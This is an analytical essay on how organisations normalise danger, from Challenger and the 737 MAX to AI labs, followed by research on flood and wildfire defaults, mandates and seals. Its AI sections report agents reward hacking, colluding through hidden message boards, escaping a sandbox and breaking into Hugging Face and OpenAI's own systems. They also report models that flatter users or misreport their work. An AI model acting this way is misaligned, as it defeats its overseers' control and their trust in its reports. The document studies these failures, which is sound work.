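The Boeing 737 MAX is a less clear case of sincere error. When Airbus announced the competing A320neo, Boeing decided to modify the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and it let regulators certify the MAX as a variant of the 737, which spared airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators.

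The Boeing 737 MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing originally meant MCAS to act only in rare conditions, but during development it gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push an aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not override it. The two crashes killed 346 people.

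The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, could have caught the problem, but it had authorised Boeing employees to do much of its safety analysis. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers overruled the agency's engineers when they raised concerns about the certification.

Boeing's small, separately approved changes to MCAS resemble NASA's gradual acceptance of erosion. But Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company overrode their concerns under commercial pressure, which is closer to the amoral calculator than to Vaughan's account of NASA. Boeing stood to lose sales if airlines had to pay for simulator training, while passengers bore the worst of the danger. A company that judges a change acceptable may have reached that view honestly or because it was convenient. The most useful lesson of the comparison may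 be that an independent regulator would help in either case.

The first Boeing 737 MAX crash showed that the aircraft had a serious problem, but the MAX stayed in service for more than four months, until the second crash.

### Four mechanisms and AI laboratories

Barkett and colleagues add a third disaster, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators had become used to handling small anomalies without reporting or analysing them. When a valve stuck open, they misread the reactor's condition, although other people in the nuclear industry had information that would have helped. Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from the three cases and earlier research, and they think these mechanisms are now at work in AI laboratories.

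| Mechanism | How it works | Main historical case | Proposed form in AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Deadlines and competition make safety work look like an obstacle, so people who urge caution have to prove their case | Challenger | A worrying test result could delay a release and help a rival |
| False assurance from prior success | People treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | Challenger | Each model released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next |
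| Structural secrecy | Division of labour and reporting lines keep warnings from those who could act on them | Three Mile Island | Safety researchers' concerns do not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | A regulator comes to trust and rely on the company it regulates | Boeing 737 MAX | Laboratories write, carry out and enforce their own safety tests |

This gives a plausible account of how a careful laboratory could still go wrong, but the three disasters are weak evidence that it happens often. Barkett and colleagues chose them for their unusually full records and acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they end in failure. If 90 per cent of all organisations with dangerous technology had these four features, and the features had nothing to do with which organisations failed, a researcher who picked three disasters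 would still have a 73 per cent chance of finding the features in all three.

Adding cases from other industries doesn't fully solve this problem. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This makes it more likely that AI laboratories have them too, but if the dynamics occur throughout every hazardous industry, something else must explain why most organisations there avoid catastrophe in most years.

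The evidence from inside AI laboratories is also ambiguous. Several safety researchers have left leading developers since 2024, and some have publicly described falling standards. They had direct knowledge of their employers, but people who resign over safety are more likely than those who stay to think that standards have fallen. Laboratories have also repeatedly revised their safety policies. Barkett and colleagues accept that a revision can reflect learning as easily as drift, and suggest comparing the dates of revisions with other events. Policies should change after new safety findings if a laboratory is learning, and loosen after a competitor's release if it is normalising danger.

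AI differs from the historical cases in two further ways. An engineer can measure how much of an O-ring has eroded, but developers often disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour is a fault. AI laboratories also employ many people whose job is to think about such dangers. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not prevent normalisation if the organisation stays the same, but they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

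### Whether companies have normalised prompt injection

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to prompt injection in December 2025. Willison (2025) quotes the core of his argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies know a language model doesn't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has written part of its input, yet they increasingly let its output trigger important actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and over time they relax their precautions or stop having people check the model's actions because "it worked last time". He thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

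If a deployer's email assistant goes a year without a successful attack, how much that shows about its defences depends on how many attacks were attempted. If nobody tried, the record would be clean however weak the defences were. If the logs show 300 attempts and no successes, such attempts probably succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, because at a 1 per cent success rate the chance of 300 failures in a row would be only about 5 per cent. A company that keeps no logs can't know which kind of record it has. Even 300 failed attempts are evidence only about similar attacks on an assistant with similar powers, so they would not justify letting the assistant pay invoices.

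Companies may also have tolerated prompt injection because it had cost them little. Willison worried at the time that nobody would take the problem seriously without a high-profile case of economic harm. For a firm, the lack of such cases is a reason to spend less. The $60,000 control in the earlier example was worth $75,800 when a successful attack would cost the firm $2 million. If an attack would cost only $200,000, the control is worth about $7,600, and the firm should decline it even if its standards have not drifted.

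Under both explanations, companies would do little while losses are small. Attacks seem to have become more common in 2026, when criminals began building tools for them. A company that had judged the risk correctly should respond to such a rise by tightening its controls, whereas one that had normalised the risk would carry on until an attack hurt it.

Rehberger's argument also needs evidence that companies once kept a stricter standard. NASA's engineers at first treated erosion as an anomaly. Many AI products have let agents act without approval from the day they went on sale, so their makers had no stricter practice to abandon. In those cases it is more accurate to say the industry never set a standard. Normalisation would accurately describe a deployer that required staff to approve every outgoing message, then dropped the requirement after a few months without problems.

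### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had written about reward hacking since the boat-racing case of 2016. In July 2026, models it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to get credit for test tasks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes in unusual detail what the company did after its staff noticed a problem.

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security weaknesses. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off safeguards that its products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but could get software through an internal service. During training in May and June, agents had learned to misuse that service to leave one another messages and reach the internet.

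| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | Staff traced an alert to the agents and their message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, so they revoked access, blocked the known weaknesses and told the software's maker |
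| 7 July | Began a new round of tests | Resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests, connected the agents to the break-in and announced it |

Accounts differ on what OpenAI resumed in early July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which reports on a talk by OpenAI researchers, says the company resumed training, and Rogero also writes that training continued. OpenAI's written accounts mention only tests. According to the technical report, staff had seen signs of the misuse in late May and on 27 June, which contradicts Rogero's statement that OpenAI was unaware of it until the service crashed.

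### What the early July response missed

After the failure of 4 July, OpenAI opened a security incident, and within two days staff had closed the weaknesses they had found. Axios reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

That was true of the weaknesses but not of the agents' behaviour. The models involved had trained while the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more common during training and had sometimes been rewarded. Closing one route did not change this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the service wiped the message board only as a side effect. The leaders of the July response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it twice.

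OpenAI treated the early July events as a breach to repair rather than a near miss that showed what its agents would do given another chance. A security engineer looking at the crash would ask how the agents got in, while someone who studied reward hacking might have asked why agents on separate tasks were cooperating and whether they would look for another way in. OpenAI seems to accept this diagnosis, since it writes that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident, and it plans to define which teams must respond.

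Structural secrecy fits these events best of the mechanisms Barkett and colleagues describe. Different groups at OpenAI had different pieces of information, and apparently nobody with the power to stop the tests combined them. The case for normalisation is weaker. Staff saw misuse in May and June and let work continue, but over about five weeks, whereas NASA tolerated erosion for years. OpenAI has also not published why staff let the test run on 27 June. They may have grown used to odd behaviour, or may have expected a hacking test to set off security alarms.

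Production pressure is harder to assess. OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in and writes that the work this required came at significant cost and delayed its research, but nothing published shows that the cost or delay influenced the decision to resume on 7 July. The tests were also partly a safety measure, because OpenAI uses the results to decide what protections a model needs before release. Anyone who wanted them finished quickly could have been motivated by safety.

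An outside company suffered the break-in, but OpenAI had left itself exposed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July, agents read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The externality therefore can't be the whole explanation, because a firm careless only about other people's losses would have protected these secrets better.

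### Measures that OpenAI could have used

OpenAI could not have repaired the weaknesses that the agents used in July, because nobody had yet discovered them, but it could have monitored the tests. Before the incident, it was already using automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but it had not extended them to these tests. Its usual product safeguards might have interfered with measuring the models' full ability, but monitoring without intervening would not have. Monitoring takes computing power, and OpenAI may have thought it was less necessary in a sandboxed test.

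OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That monitor includes improvements based on what OpenAI learned from the incident, so the version available in early July might have missed more. But even a weaker monitor would have had a good chance of catching something, because the agents openly discussed what they were doing.

The impossible tasks in the test were another known problem. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might have no solution, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had reduced cheating on an impossible task by letting models skip it. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's agents had that choice, because OpenAI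 has not published the instructions it gave them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI has since started expanding the training that rewards a model for stopping safely when a task is broken.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they feared it would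 reject an answer they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

This is strong evidence that the break-in was reward hacking and not a separate kind of failure, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the May sightings, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. They also did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

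The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, and they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

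The public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew before 7 July. Some of its disclosures are easier to believe because they are embarrassing, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. But a company facing lawsuits and official inquiries also has reason to prefer an account in which its leaders didn't know. Barkett and colleagues recommend an investigator for AI like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which examines crashes independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. Such a body could have asked for the messages that OpenAI's staff sent one another in June.

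### How much hindsight adds

The warnings look clearer now because we know which ones mattered. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its summary published the same day it used the stronger "should have".

To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts staff received and what usually followed. Suppose hacking tests set off 200 such alerts a year, one in 200 precedes serious harm, and each pause delays research by a day. Pausing every time would delay research by 200 days to prevent one case of serious harm. This might be worthwhile, but someone who let the test continue would be right 199 times out of 200. If alerts that involved a secret message board were much rarer, perhaps two or three a year, continuing would be much harder to defend.

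The event surprised even one of the outside investigators, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows. It would be unfair to expect an on-call engineer to have foreseen hundreds of agents attacking another company together.

However, a more modest prediction would have been enough. By early July, public evidence suggested that blocking one way to cheat often leads agents to look for another. The Qwen Team had described this in February. Rogero also cites tests from March in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and tried to find and decode the answers, succeeding twice and failing sixteen times. A developer who knew of these cases could reasonably have expected the agents to try again after 7 July, and could have watched for it.

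In a separate incident, OpenAI paused another unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. KQED reports that the company disclosed this incident one day before it announced its role in the break-in. The two incidents may have looked very different to the staff who dealt with them, but a pause was an ordinary option.

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof back on those who want to continue, where NASA had originally placed it. If the rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, staff could not have let the test run just because nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

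### Known faults that stopped a release

OpenAI has also withdrawn or held back models because of known faults. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Sycophancy was already a familiar fault, and OpenAI's own guidelines told its models to avoid it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release.

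OpenAI explained the following month that some testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because its automated tests and user trials looked good and it had no release test for sycophancy. As before the Challenger launch, decision-makers overruled people with a vague but correct worry because the record looked reassuring. OpenAI had also begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery.

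OpenAI withdrew the version quickly because millions of people could see the fault for themselves, many complained publicly, and the company could easily restore the previous version. None of these conditions applies to prompt injection. Most users never see an attack, and no earlier version of the product is immune.

OpenAI gave up more in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned to launch the model in October and that it was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had done, and it sometimes pressed on without asking for permission or used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the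 model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is good evidence that a developer can resist commercial pressure, even in close competition with others. Why OpenAI changed its behaviour is less clear. The company may have learned from July, when its agents had also gone beyond their tasks. It may also have calculated that another incident so soon after the first would harm it more than cancelling a launch. A better test will come after a year or two without a public failure, when memories and outside scrutiny have faded.

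The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were also unusually easy to act on, because OpenAI could compare the model with a better-behaved predecessor. If developers judge each model mainly against the last one, a fault that stays at the same level can pass every release review, because the failure rate they have already accepted becomes the standard for the next model. To prevent this, a developer would have to set a fixed limit in advance, such as a maximum success rate for prompt injection attacks, and hold back any model that exceeded it, even one that improved on its predecessor.

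## Evaluations of defaults, mandates and seals in disaster preparedness

A developer that sets a limit before testing a model has less room to rationalize releasing it. Natural disaster researchers have looked for similar ways to protect people who might otherwise delay a decision or make the wrong one, including defaults, mandates and seals. A default is the option that applies unless someone chooses another. A mandate is a legal or contractual requirement to take a protective measure. A seal certifies that a property has passed an inspection against a protective standard.

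A default can also test for bias, because it changes neither the price nor the risk. A mandate, a grant or a discount changes what people stand to gain or lose, so it would work on both optimists and people who calculate perfectly.

### The behavioural risk audit

Kunreuther and Meyer set out the behavioural risk audit, their method of planning around the six biases, in five steps, with wildfire as the example:

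1. Specify the context, meaning the hazard and the people it threatens, such as homeowners in towns exposed to wildfire.
2. Describe how each of the six biases would appear in that context. An optimistic homeowner would expect the house to escape damage.
3. Work out what each bias would leave undone. The optimistic homeowner would undervalue fireproof materials.
4. Look for remedies. Planners could show vividly what a fire would do, or offer enough money to make the materials worth buying even for someone who underestimates the risk.
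5. Decide which remedies to use first, given the budget and how well they work together. A cheap information campaign might counter optimism, amnesia and myopia at once.

In a 2018 brief, Meyer and Kunreuther fill in the fourth step for floods. The brief reports no trials of its own, so the last column below draws on other research.

| Bias | Suggested remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | A long-term loan for flood-proofing, combined with a lower insurance premium | Proposal |
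| Amnesia | Policies that renew automatically for several years at a constant premium | Proposal |
| Optimism | Giving the chance of a flood over 25 years instead of one | Tested in experiments |
| Inertia | Including flood cover unless the owner removes it, or requiring it for a mortgage | Defaults tested in experiments, requirements in force in some countries |
| Simplification | Giving residents examples of what a flood could do | Proposal |
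| Herding | Publicising a norm of safety and awarding seals | Seals in use, but their effect on neighbours is a "hope" |

Wharton's *Choice Architecture and Insurance* also lists later experiments with an opt-out for earthquake protection and with messages about social norms for flood preparation.

The family in the earlier example could spend $1,500 on flood-proofing and save an average of $400 a year. If they borrowed the money for 20 years at 10 per cent, they would repay about $176 a year. If their insurer then reduced the premium by the full $400, they would be $224 better off in the first year, and even a myopic family could see the benefit. The remedy fails if the insurer doesn't lower the premium. The loan would also help the Bensons, who understood the risk but couldn't afford the work, so its success wouldn't show that myopia had been the problem.

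The audit is better suited to producing ideas for remedies than to explaining why people neglect a precaution. In the second step, planners consider how each bias would appear, but no step requires them to check whether the people concerned are biased at all, or whether the measure would be worth its cost to them. A planner could therefore complete the audit for almost any missing precaution and end up with six untested explanations.

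### Defaults in car and flood insurance

New Jersey and Pennsylvania changed their laws so that drivers could choose whether their car insurance included the right to sue for pain and suffering after an accident. The standard policy included this right in Pennsylvania, where drivers could give it up, but not in New Jersey, where drivers could add it. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, used this difference as a natural experiment and found that a higher percentage of drivers had the right to sue in Pennsylvania than in New Jersey.

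These drivers were spending their own money on insurance, which makes the result more convincing than a survey. But drivers in the two states may also have differed in how much they valued the right to sue, and that right is very different from protection against a rare disaster.

Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021), in *Default options and insurance demand*, surveyed 599 homeowners in the Netherlands and 588 in the UK. They asked each to imagine a new home with a 1 in 1,250 chance of flooding each year, and told them that the government would not pay for any damage. Flood cover cost €64 a year, or the equivalent in pounds. This was a fair price, because the average flood would cause €80,000 of damage and €80,000 ÷ 1,250 is €64. The researchers randomly gave half the homeowners a fire and burglary policy to which they could add flood cover. The others' policy already included flood cover,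 which they could remove.

About half of the Dutch homeowners bought flood cover when they had to add it, and about 70 per cent did when they had to remove it. Robinson and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 to 18 percentage points. Both groups saw the same risk and the same prices with and without the cover, so a difference this large suggests that many people had no settled view of what it was worth.

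In the UK the default made no overall difference. About 83 per cent of homeowners chose the cover either way, which left less room for an increase. Experience also seems to have mattered:

- Among UK homeowners who reported no flood and no current flood insurance, and who were not inclined to take risks, the default raised purchases by 10 to 12 percentage points.
- Homeowners who said they already had flood insurance bought slightly less of it when it was the default, though this could be chance.
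- Homeowners whose own home had flooded clearly bought less when it was the default.

Robinson and colleagues suggest that people with firm preferences felt pushed and reacted against it. That is possible, but only about 9 per cent of the UK sample, or roughly 50 people, had been through a flood, so the size of the reversal is very uncertain. In two earlier experiments they cite, a health insurance default lost its effect as people repeated the decision, and a carbon offset default had no effect on environmental economists at a conference. Defaults may therefore work best on people who have thought least about the choice.

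The researchers also asked homeowners how much they would regret being uninsured after a flood, and whether the cover was too expensive. Dutch homeowners who started with the cover expected more regret and were less likely to find it too expensive. These two answers accounted for about a third of the default's effect. However, the homeowners answered just after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

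The survey's main weakness is that nobody paid anything. Half of the Dutch homeowners "bought" cover even when they had to add it, but only about 2 per cent said they actually had flood insurance. Some may not have known they could buy it, and real policies cost different amounts, but the gap is too wide to predict actual sales from the survey. The difference between the two randomly chosen groups is more trustworthy than the share who "bought" cover in either. Real defaults could have a larger effect, because changing a real policy takes a phone call or a form, while either choice in the survey took a moment.

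A default can also leave people paying for cover they don't need, particularly where premiums exceed the expected damage. Robinson and colleagues suggest "smart defaults" that would automatically include cover only for some homes, such as those on low ground near a river. Flood insurance pays for repairs but doesn't prevent the damage.

### Giving the risk over a longer period

A longer time horizon also leaves the payoffs alone. Meyer and Kunreuther suggest telling homeowners that a hurricane with a 1 in 100 chance each year has a "greater than 1-in-4" chance of striking at least once in 25 years. The arithmetic is wrong. If the yearly chance is p and the years are independent, the chance of at least one hurricane in n years is:

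1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of a hurricane is 1 per cent each year, the chance of avoiding one for 25 years is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 22 per cent. Adding 1 per cent 25 times gives 25 per cent, which is too high because it counts 25-year periods with two hurricanes twice. The chance doesn't pass 1 in 4 until the 29th year. The error is small, but officials should avoid it if they want people to trust the number.

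The method itself has better support. Chaudhry and colleagues suspected that the effect might not last, because people often ignore stated odds once they have experience of their own. A homeowner might take the 25-year figure seriously at first, then stop believing it after several dry years. In six experiments with high stakes and real payments, the effect stayed the same size when people made repeated decisions and saw the outcomes. This is good evidence that the effect can survive some experience, though an experiment can't reproduce living in the same house for ten dry years.

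Stating a risk over a longer period may help less when the yearly chance is very small. Chicago Booth's *How Can Discount Brands Stay Discounted?* explains that presenting a yearly risk of 1 per cent as about 10 per cent over ten years could help, but that a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent is still only 1 per cent over ten years, which might not be enough. The article suggests that insurers could instead quote an 18 per cent chance over 200 years. That figure is correct, but no homeowner will own a house that long. Someone who plans to move after five years faces a 4.9 per cent chance of a 1-in-100-year flood, so even the 25-year figure overstates their risk. The researchers add that people may give less weight to stated odds if they think the risk is changing, as it is with the climate.

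### Flood insurance as a condition of a mortgage

A mandate doesn't depend on how people see the risk. British mortgage lenders require flood insurance, and insurers include it in standard home policies. Robinson and colleagues cite a figure of about 95 per cent for UK homeowners with flood insurance, but only 39 per cent of the homeowners they surveyed said they had it. Many people are probably insured without knowing it, which no information campaign could achieve because campaigns work only on people who notice them.

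The gap between 95 per cent in the UK and 2 per cent in the Netherlands reflects more than the mandate. The UK has had more floods in recent years, its insurers bundle flood cover with cover for other damage, and a national scheme subsidises premiums for high-risk households. The Dutch also trust their dikes more than the British trust their flood defences.

The United States has a similar requirement for many borrowers in high-risk zones, but compliance appears to be weak. In the records that Michel-Kerjan and colleagues studied, policies in those zones lasted hardly any longer than policies elsewhere. This evidence is indirect and doesn't give a compliance rate, because some owners have no mortgage and others move or pay off their loans. But it suggests that when a requirement is checked only once, compliance can decline much as voluntary insurance does.

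### Building codes and the age of a house

Building codes can reduce disaster damage, but it is hard to measure by how much, because codes mainly apply to new houses, which differ from old ones in other ways. Their roofs have had less time to wear out, and builders may have put them on different kinds of land. If newer houses survive a storm better, the code may be only part of the reason.

Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) estimated the benefits of Florida's hurricane code from yearly insurance claims, totaled by zip code, for homes built in different decades. The claims show how newer homes performed in real storms, but other changes between those decades could be mistaken for effects of the code. Zip-code totals also don't show which homes faced the strongest wind. An earlier study by Dehring and Halek followed several hundred individual homes through Hurricane Charley in 2004. *Mandated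 vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021) reports that the two studies reached conflicting results, so neither gives a dependable figure for what a hurricane code saves.

Baylis and Boomhower's own study of wildfire could separate the effect of building rules from the effect of a house's age much better. After a fire in the Oakland hills killed 25 people in 1991, California began to require fire-resistant roofs on new homes in many hazardous areas. In 2008 it added rules for walls, windows, vents and decks. The study uses records of 55,408 single-family homes in the path of 112 wildfires in California and four other western states between 2003 and 2020. The fires destroyed 39 per cent of them.

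One study of wildfire building codes compared homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire, so that the homes faced nearly the same flames, wind and firefighting. It then repeated the comparison in places without a wildfire code. If newer homes survived better simply because they were newer, they should have survived better there too.

Where the state sets the building code, homes built between 1998 and 2007 were about 11 percentage points less likely to burn down than older homes in places without a code, and homes built from 2008 onwards were about 16 points less likely. Homes built before 1998 did about equally well in both kinds of area. In places without a code, newer homes did only slightly better than older ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Subtracting that small improvement from the improvement in areas with the code puts the code's effect at 13.1 percentage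 points.

Two other patterns support this result. Survival improved soon after the rules changed and had not been improving steadily before, and homes built just before and just after the change were similar in size and land slope. The true effect may be larger, because some owners of older homes had since installed fire-resistant roofs.

The code also protected neighbours. An older home within 10 metres raised a house's chance of burning down by about 2 percentage points, while a home built to the code at that distance barely raised it. Homes more than 40 metres away made no difference, as we would expect if the cause was fire spreading between buildings rather than some general feature of the neighbourhood.

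### Whether homeowners were wrong to leave out fire protection

The effect of the code is smaller than the effect of the protection it requires, because some owners would have protected their homes anyway. Baylis and Boomhower estimate, from inspection records they admit are limited, that about a third would have done so. The code therefore changed about two-thirds of homes, and protection's effect on those homes was about 19.5 percentage points (13.1 ÷ 0.67).

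This allows us to apply the expected-value test. Baylis and Boomhower estimate that building a new home to the code costs an extra $15,660, and that losing a home costs about $978,000, including its contents, temporary housing and the clean-up. If the chance of a serious fire is 1 per cent a year, the average yearly saving is:

0.01 × 0.195 × $978,000 ≈ $1,900

The protection is worth about $33,000 over 40 years at a discount rate of 5 per cent, roughly twice its cost. Baylis and Boomhower find that it breaks even at a yearly fire risk of about 0.45 per cent for an isolated home and 0.27 per cent for a home with four close neighbours. Fully converting an existing home costs $62,760 and is worthwhile only where the danger is extreme. A code that covered every old house, or every low-risk town, would force many owners to spend more than the protection was worth.

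At a fire risk of 1 per cent, society gains from protecting a new home, but an owner who declined wasn't necessarily biased. Insurance can separate the owner's interests from society's much more than harm to neighbours does, because the benefit to each close neighbour is only about a sixth of the benefit to the home itself. Suppose an insurer would pay two-thirds of the loss and doesn't lower its premium for a fireproof roof. The owner's share of the $33,000 is then only $11,000, less than the protection costs. An owner who didn't mind taking risks could decline without making a mistake, although many people would pay extra to avoid losing even the uninsured third.

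Baylis and Boomhower (2026) attribute low voluntary take-up to misperceived risks, externalities and problems in insurance markets in the published version of their study, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*. Comparing streets can't show how much each factor contributes, because a mandate overrides all of them at once. A mandate can therefore help a government that doesn't know why people are unprotected, but it is much less useful for researching the reasons.

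In places without codes, several voluntary national programmes gave homeowners information and incentives to protect their houses, but newer homes showed no clear improvement. This suggests that encouragement alone does little, though nobody recorded which homeowners the programmes reached.

Mandates are also harder to pass than voluntary schemes. Attempts to adopt statewide wildfire codes failed in Oregon and Colorado. In California, where many local governments could choose, 151 of 208 either accepted the state's hazard zones or said their own rules were equally strong. Some towns adopted the building rules but refused to be labeled very high fire hazard zones because they feared the label would lower property values. One state fire official said the label made no difference as long as a town adopted the rules.

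### How homes with a FORTIFIED seal came through Hurricane Sally

A seal marks a house as safe instead of marking a town as dangerous, so the same concern about property values encourages protection. The best-studied example is FORTIFIED, a voluntary American standard from the Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety (IBHS). The Roof level requires stronger nails, a waterproof layer beneath the shingles, and better edges and vents. The Gold level adds tougher windows and doors and connects the roof, walls and foundations so that wind cannot easily pull them apart. An independent evaluator inspects each house, and IBHS checks the evidence before awarding the seal.

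Hurricane Sally struck the Alabama coast in September 2020 and was the first to hit a large number of these homes. For *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025), the Alabama Department of Insurance and the University of Alabama's Center for Risk and Insurance Research collected details of 40,195 insurance policies, including 7,417 for homes with the seal. They compared each sealed home with the nearest conventional one within a quarter of a mile, so both had faced similar wind and rain. They left out damage from falling trees, which the standard isn't designed to prevent.

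Several towns in the area had adopted building codes with the same construction requirements as FORTIFIED, but local officials did the inspections. The researchers also compared these "code" homes with their conventional neighbours.

| Type of home | Homes compared | Share with a claim | Share of conventional neighbours with a claim | Reduction in claims | Average payout per home | Average payout per conventional neighbour |
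|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTIFIED Roof | 1,558 | 5% | 18% | 73% | $791 | $3,341 |
| Code Roof | 6,411 | 12% | 18% | 34% | $3,018 | $3,750 |
| FORTIFIED Gold | 5,150 | 6% | 24% | 76% | $938 | $4,897 |
| Code Gold | 460 | 6% | 17% | 66% | $745 | $3,643 |

Sealed homes clearly did much better than their neighbours, but the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the seal from that of roof age. The first FORTIFIED homes in the area were about ten years old when Sally hit, whereas a conventional neighbour could have had a worn roof from the 1990s. Some of the 73 per cent reduction may therefore come from having a new roof of any kind. The researchers collected data on roof age but left its analysis for later reports.

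New roofs seem unlikely to explain most of the advantage of FORTIFIED-certified homes. Code Roof homes also had fairly new roofs, since the towns adopted the codes between 2012 and 2019, yet they had only 34 per cent fewer claims than their neighbours. The researchers suspect that inspection explains the difference, because FORTIFIED evaluators must verify every part of the standard, while a local official may not be able to see every detail on an ordinary visit.

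There are other possible explanations. The researchers identified code homes by their location and the date of the building or roof, so they may have included some whose builders had ignored the code. Owners who paid for an extra inspection may also have looked after their homes better. And at the Gold level, code homes did about as well as sealed ones, which is difficult to explain if independent inspection is important. That result is uncertain because code Gold homes had only 27 claims, but the researchers say they don't know why the two levels differ. The evidence for independent inspection is promising but needs to be tested with data from another storm.

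Falling trees caused 46 per cent of all the claims, so they matter to an insurer even if they don't test the standard. In a simple comparison of averages that included them, FORTIFIED Roof homes had 56 per cent fewer claims than conventional ones. The Department commissioned the study and promotes the standard, and IBHS, which created the standard, gave technical help, so both had an interest in a good result. Two outside academics reviewed drafts, and the figures come from 86 insurers, which would have paid the claims whatever the study found.

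### Whether the seal or the money persuaded people

Alabama had 4 homes with the seal in 2010, 1,372 in 2015 and 52,805 in 2024, according to a chart in Powell (2025), *Resilience in Alabama*. In the state's two coastal counties, nearly a fifth of single-family homes now have one. It would be easy to credit the seal with this growth, but homeowners had several other reasons to take part:

- Since 2009, Alabama has required insurers to give discounts for homes that meet the standard. For the wind part of the premium, they now range from 20 per cent for an older FORTIFIED Roof to 50 per cent for a new Gold home.
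- From 2012, towns began to adopt the same construction rules as part of their building codes.
- Since 2016, the state has given grants of up to $10,000 for a new roof, which costs about $13,000 on average.
- Insurers must offer coastal homeowners an option that pays to rebuild a damaged house to the FORTIFIED Roof standard.

The grants can't have started the growth, because the number of homes with the seal rose from 333 to 1,372 in the year before the first grant. They paid for only about 8,700 homes, and in *Fortified homes performed better during Hurricane Sally than traditional construction, study shows* (2025), the Alabama Department of Insurance credits the private market with the other 83 per cent. The grants may still have helped indirectly by giving contractors and evaluators enough work to justify learning the standard. But "private market" overstates the market's role, because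 those homes earned a compulsory discount and were often in towns where the law already required the same construction. Scientific American's *Hurricane-Resistant Building Code Helped Protect Alabama from Sally's Winds* quotes Powell as saying that towns began to adopt the standard as the evidence for it accumulated, so voluntary use may have helped bring about the mandates.

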